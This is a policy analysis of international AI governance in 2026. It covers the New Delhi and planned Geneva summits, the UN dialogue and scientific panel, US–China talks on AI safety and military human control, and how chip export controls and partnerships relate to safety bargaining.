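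Some participants valued the New Delhi summit for specific gains. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026), Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues welcomed the pledge on testing models in more languages as "no easy feat", after years of work by researchers and campaigners. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Nolan that behind the photo opportunities he had seen "real hunger" to build AI that was open-source, sovereign and suited to local cultures. These supporters wanted their subjects on the agenda for their own sake and didn't think they were trading anything for safety.

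Workers' interests got more attention in Paris than in New Delhi. The Paris statement made the future of work a priority, and the summit produced a separate document on the subject, reproduced in Asians in Tech's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work*. New Delhi narrowed the subject mainly to training, with voluntary principles on reskilling and a guide to developing the workforce. Unions generally also want employers to consult them before introducing AI and to protect workers from constant monitoring, but a reskilling guide gives them no such commitments to enforce.

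The safety campaigners complained about what the final text left out. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed issues from child safety to loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". His account suggests that the wide agenda had not stopped participants from worrying about catastrophe, and that their concerns were dropped when officials turned the discussions into a text every government could accept.

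Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, was more patient. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he said of the company pledges, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. The Helsinki Final Act gives some support to that hope, but the Act set up follow-up meetings, and the New Delhi declaration doesn't provide for any review.

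*Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, an expert comment published by the University of Oxford after the summit, judged the American and British refusals to sign the summit's statement perhaps more significant than the statement. It also pointed out that Vance's speech contained ethical arguments that could support some kinds of regulation. For example, he attacked safety rules partly because they protect dominant companies from competition, a complaint governments can address with antitrust law.

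Kratsios opposed both the old agenda and parts of the new one. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" kept developing countries out of the AI economy, using the usual argument for widening the agenda as an argument against focusing on safety. He then announced that the United States would offer development finance to countries that import American AI, a programme to bring their companies into the American supply chain, and technical volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps.

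These offers resemble the side payments that supporters of a package deal have in mind, but Kratsios asked for no safety commitments in return. He wanted customers for American technology. "They build it; it's yours," he told the delegates. A country that can get chips and financing on commercial terms has less reason to accept testing rules in exchange for them.

### Where the safety work went

Safety became less prominent over the course of the summits. It was the subject of the Bletchley meeting and one of three subjects in Seoul. In the New Delhi declaration, the section on secure and trusted AI takes up about 100 of the more than 800 words, and it recognises "the importance of security" without naming a danger. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event had felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

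It is less clear whether safety work also lost staff. The British and American institutes kept testing models for severe dangers after changing their names in 2025. Summit declarations don't set the institutes' budgets, and the changes at the American institute followed a US election, so it would be wrong to attribute what happened at either institute to the agenda in Paris or New Delhi.

Part of the work moved into domestic law. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. California requires large frontier developers to publish one. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer in California can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Both laws give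 legal force to a practice that companies had adopted voluntarily and that the Seoul commitments spread.

This is the strongest evidence that a summit produced depth, and the number of signatories had little to do with it. A small group of developers wrote the first frameworks, the Seoul summit pressed others to follow, and two legislatures made them compulsory for companies operating in their markets. Many of the leading developers are based in California, so its law binds companies that the federal government has been reluctant to regulate. It does not directly affect developers in China.

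Still, the summits were among the few places where American and Chinese ministers discussed loss of control in the same room, and they may have lost that role, which domestic law can't fill. By 2026 the Chinese presence was limited, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), while the United States and its allies sent more visible delegations. China still endorsed the summit's declaration.

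### The plan for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for it, using AI for prosperity and progress for all and promoting the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the CERN physics laboratory from 2016 to 2025, will shape the programme and seek support from governments and scientists. Consultations and preparatory events open to governments, companies and civil society will run until the summit.

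The agenda therefore remains broad, although the description of a main theme again includes the word "safe". The Swiss government had not published a draft declaration by August 2026, and its outline does not mention catastrophic risk or the thresholds promised in Seoul. The government deliberately left the framework open enough to accommodate new developments in AI.

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, wants to emphasise including everyone, developing countries among them, and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) reports that Swiss officials hoped to align innovation with a "rules-based international order". The United States may find that language hard to accept if it keeps the position it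 took in New Delhi.

ICT4Peace's consultation report, *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), advised Switzerland to rely on its reputation as a trusted host instead of competing on size. Contributors wanted practical tools that would stay useful after the meeting. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reported a modest planned budget of about six million Swiss francs and said the government has ruled that sponsors must have no influence.

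The intervals between summits have grown from six months to nine, then twelve, and now sixteen. If governments revived the work on risk thresholds at the Geneva summit, more than three years would have passed since Seoul, and models would be far more capable than those the ministers had in mind. The companies that signed in New Delhi are due to publish their data on AI use by the Geneva summit.

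## Separate forums: the UN dialogue and the US–China talks

Governments that want both a safety agreement and a wide discussion of AI could pursue them in separate forums. Velasco and colleagues proposed this for the summit series in a memo written before the Paris meeting. Its thirty authors included Chinese academics and Google DeepMind staff, though they didn't necessarily agree with every recommendation.

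The memo sets out three possible scopes, ranging from the safety of advanced AI alone to AI issues of every kind. It recommends two tracks to keep advanced AI at the centre while avoiding a summit only about safety, which might seem to ignore the technology's benefits.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governing advanced AI | Using advanced AI in the public interest |
| Participants | A core group of leading AI countries, with AI companies possibly as observers | A wider group of countries |
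| Who sets the agenda | Track 1 countries | The summit's host |
| Political declarations | The main effort goes here | Other kinds of results |

They gave two main reasons. The first was that a small group can reach concrete agreements more easily than a universal one, which risks "watered-down outcomes". The second was that no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems, whereas countries with fewer resources could already discuss AI in general at global institutions such as the UN.

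The split would stop a dispute over labour or energy from holding up a text on testing. It would also make some trades harder. If the country that wants testing rules and the country that wants computing power sit in different meetings, they can't easily trade one for the other.

### States outside the first track

Velasco and colleagues expected critics to call Track 1 "a small club of rich countries". They suggested fifteen countries and the European Union as possible members, including China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but no country in Africa or Latin America. Brazil and Kenya, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, would have moved to Track 2. Only Track 1 members could host a summit, and they would form the committee that helped decide whom to invite to Track 2, so Track 2 countries would have little control over their own track.

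Governments have less reason to follow a rule they had no part in writing, as Podar and colleagues argued about the earlier summits. How much this matters depends on the rule. A limit on training the largest models would bind very few countries at first, so the absence of the others would do little harm. But companies can rent computing power abroad, so if the United States and China limited training at home, a developer might move a large training run to a data centre in a country outside the agreement. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia are both building large data centres, and neither is on the list.

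The memo partly addresses this by recommending membership criteria, such as a country's AI capabilities or its authority over leading developers, that governments would review periodically. Adding the computing power on a country's territory to these criteria would bring in the states that could undermine a limit on training, while still leaving out most of the world.

In 2026 governments ended up with something similar to the two-track plan for the summits, though they had not adopted the plan itself. The UN opened a forum for every country, and the United States and China began their own talks. The two forums share no organisers, and the smaller one has two members instead of sixteen.

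### What governments asked for at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, and the forum first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an article by three legal scholars. The UN describes the forum on its website (*Global Dialogue on AI Governance*) as a place to discuss cooperation and share best practices. The tasks listed there do not include negotiating commitments.

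The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between countries that have it and those that don't, safety, and human rights and oversight. Safety therefore had its own session, as it had its own section in the Seoul statement. Even so, participants kept returning to access to technology in their statements. The three scholars found that participants often called for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

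Governments may have saved their views on military AI for the UN's separate talks on autonomous weapons, which would explain part of that gap. It wouldn't explain why civilian dangers, such as losing control of a commercial model, got so little attention.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the UN dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only kind of contributor to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions. Most of the other groups ranked safety first. Governments may still care about safety, but their ranking suggests that a forum where every state has an equal voice will spend much of its time on access to AI, however the organisers divide the agenda.

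The statements also differed on basic values. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Türkiye nor Japan mentioned human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The EU also asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. An adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

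This offers some encouragement to supporters of a broad coalition. The legal scholars think universal access is the one subject on which the UN forum could produce commitments, if countries also become able to set conditions on the technology they receive. A poorer country that received both computing power and trained inspectors would be better able to test the models it uses. But Tanner and colleagues report no proposal to make access depend on such testing.

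The UN's work on safety has come mainly from its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up alongside the dialogue. The panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's first report covers seven areas, including the economy, security and child safety. The panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warns that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

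The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Their choice makes the panel easier for both Washington and Beijing to tolerate, but it leaves the harder task of agreeing on policy to the dialogue, which can't negotiate. The panel may also outlast the dialogue, because it has a three-year term and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

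Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models.

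### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

The two governments had tried to talk about AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

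Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry was more cautious, confirming on 19 May only that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI.

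Officials held a first round of AI talks shortly before the Washington summit, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The summit produced the clearest agreement of the year. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still called it AI.

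Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. A hotline is also useful only if both sides are willing to answer it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

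The Shenzhen results are harder to verify because they come mostly from interviews and one-sided accounts.

| Claim | Source | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders favour "minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump, in an NBC interview | He said they had not discussed a definition |
| Humans should take part in all major military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a CNBC interview | He called it an agreement between the presidents |
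| AI should always remain under human control | Xi, in the Chinese account of the meeting | A call for closer coordination, with no mention of weapons |

Trump's remark appears in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report by the news aggregator BigGo Finance. On the same day, he opposed strong regulation of AI and said he would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions in its headline. Xi's remark, reported in Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), supports the general idea of Bessent's statement but not its details.

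If Bessent is right, the understanding covers more than the one in Lima, which was limited to nuclear weapons. In the interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He didn't say which actions count as major, or whether a human must approve each strike or only the whole operation. How much the understanding changes depends on what the two armed forces would have done without it. Few generals want to hand a war over to software, so it may change little today, but it could matter more if AI becomes so much faster than human commanders that waiting for them looks like a disadvantage.

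It isn't clear whether the round of talks planned for November took place. Bessent named the military understanding as one of the trip's major achievements, but AsiaOne's report of the interview doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. A missed date would be an early warning that the September agreement might not last, since its schedule was one of the few parts that anyone outside the two governments could check.

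### Announced together or tied together

At each meeting the leaders discussed AI alongside subjects that had nothing to do with it.

| Meeting | AI | Trade | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue between governments | 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, talks on rare earths | No agreement |
| Washington, September | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Further work on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods, coal purchases, a longer trade truce | Licensed chips still not reaching China |
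| Shenzhen, November | Human control and "minimum guardrails" | Talks on farm goods, but no deal announced | The United States had tightened its limits three days earlier |

The two governments' statements don't make any AI item conditional on a trade item, or the reverse, although this looks like a package deal. Later events also count against a link. The tariff cuts were still unfinished in September and November, yet the leaders made new statements about AI. If either government had been holding back on AI until it got its tariff cuts, the AI talks should have stalled.

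Chips are a better test because China cared about them and the United States acted against its wishes. On 16 November the US Department of Commerce further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Three days later, Xi called for more coordination on AI risks rather than cancelling the discussion of AI in protest. The United States also did not relax its controls in return for China's cooperation. Bessent praised Trump's "very firm line" on chips in the same interview in which he described the military understanding.

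A private condition could still exist. Kissinger made his offer on missile defence privately to the Soviet ambassador, and historians learned the details later. Another possible explanation for the missing link is that the AI items required so little that neither government had reason to demand a concession in return. A phone line and a series of meetings require almost nothing of a developer. The events of 2026 therefore show that the two countries can agree on undemanding measures without a trade, but they can't show whether a more demanding measure, such as a limit on training, would require a trade.

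Even without a formal link, progress or setbacks on one issue may affect the others. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thought the two governments might start with farm trade because it was easier than AI or chips and could build trust. If he is right, progress on farm trade could help AI safety by improving relations. But relations could also worsen. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and goodwill that depends on two leaders is a weak basis for an arrangement meant to outlast them.

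The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and its future may depend on a meeting of the two leaders in Miami in mid-December. If the truce lapsed and the AI channel kept working, that would be good evidence that the channel is separate from the trade dispute. If one side stopped answering, the two issues would have been linked in practice, much as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan held up the SALT II treaty.

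### Whether chips belong in the safety talks

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue for keeping export controls out of the talks. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. The two governments would not trade concessions, and MacCarthy and Schonander specifically reject a deal in which China would get more powerful chips in return for restricting its open-source models.

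MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who is also one of the Oxford memo's thirty authors. Each country would adopt a safety measure because it thought the measure was wise, whatever the other did. They see the Lima statement as a model. Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither made his restraint depend on the other's.

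Such a statement has no depth as Downs and colleagues defined it, because both countries would have kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons anyway. The technical talks could still have some depth, because information can change what a government does. Suppose Chinese scientists found that a common safeguard failed when a user split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. If they told their American counterparts, companies in both countries might fix it without either government making a concession.

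The 2024 talks in Geneva veered into politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The new talks may be even more likely to drift this way. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that trade negotiators on both sides now coordinate AI issues. It predicts that the dialogue will lean towards trade-related questions, including export controls. Bessent handles both tariffs and the AI channel.

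Some Chinese experts also prefer a narrow agenda. One scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommends technical exchanges on testing, exercises that simulate AI emergencies and a channel for incidents. She also warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Both countries would want to avoid that regardless of chip prices.

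The opposite view is that China may eventually ask for something in return for cooperating on AI risk. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) describes Beijing as trying to head off new tariffs and export controls, and a government with that aim will notice that the United States wants its cooperation. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported before the Washington summit that even the chips the United States had licensed for sale to China were not moving.

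The two views mostly concern different kinds of agreement. Suppose an incident channel is worth 1 to each country. Both will accept it on its own, so a Chinese demand for chips would only risk losing something China wants. Now suppose a freeze on training at current levels is worth 4 to the United States, but China would lose 2 because it would be stuck behind. China will refuse unless it gains at least 2 on another issue. Chips worth 3 to China could make a deal possible if the United States would lose less than 4 by supplying them, but not if it expects to lose 5.

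Who needs compensation also depends on how negotiators design the limit. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. A single ceiling on the size of training runs would therefore probably restrict American companies first and let Chinese ones catch up. The United States would then be the side asking for compensation, and China could offer a reliable supply of rare earths.

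MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls and wants to keep them out of the safety talks. These aims are hard to reconcile, because the United States would be asking China to limit its AI, and offering nothing in return, while working to extend its own lead. China might agree if it feared an accident more than it feared falling behind.

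Chips may be losing some of their value as a bargaining tool. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, an offer of H200s would not persuade China, and an offer of better chips would meet fierce resistance from members of Congress who want stricter limits. For now, MacCarthy and Schonander's advice fits what the two governments are discussing. It would be much less useful if the governments moved on to limits that burden one of them more than the other.

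### What China's partnerships buy

China has been offering AI to the rest of the world while it talks to the United States. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and plans to base in the city. The Chinese government presents itself as a partner that helps countries build their own AI. It also published a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing power, open ecosystems and security governance.

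These offers would be side payments for safety only if countries had to accept safety commitments to receive them. Tanner and colleagues describe no such condition. Participants in the discussion they summarise thought the new organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. They also thought China had helped other countries' AI development more through open-source models than through diplomatic promises. Because anyone can download those models, China can't use them to reward countries for accepting safety commitments.

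The 29 signatories give China support for an institution it leads. That support may help China in later arguments over who should write the rules for AI, but it is little evidence that those countries would accept testing or incident reporting. It may also be weak, since a country can join a Chinese organisation and keep buying American services. The security part of the plan could still help if it spread testing methods. Chinese law already uses categories of risk similar to those in the international scientific reports, including misuse and malfunction.

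The American offers don't call for limits on dangerous models either. Pax Silica, an alliance to secure chip supplies, had 24 signatories by the summer, including India, which joined in February. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Because the United States and China are competing to supply partners, each has a reason to drop conditions that the other doesn't impose.

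The United States showed that same month that it can withhold access. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the company withdrew Fable from the public altogether. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. In principle, it could make access to such models depend on a safety promise, but the order gave foreign governments no way to earn access back. Many members of Pax Silica now want reassurance that they won't be cut off again, and several firms have turned to Chinese models where American ones are harder to get or cost more.
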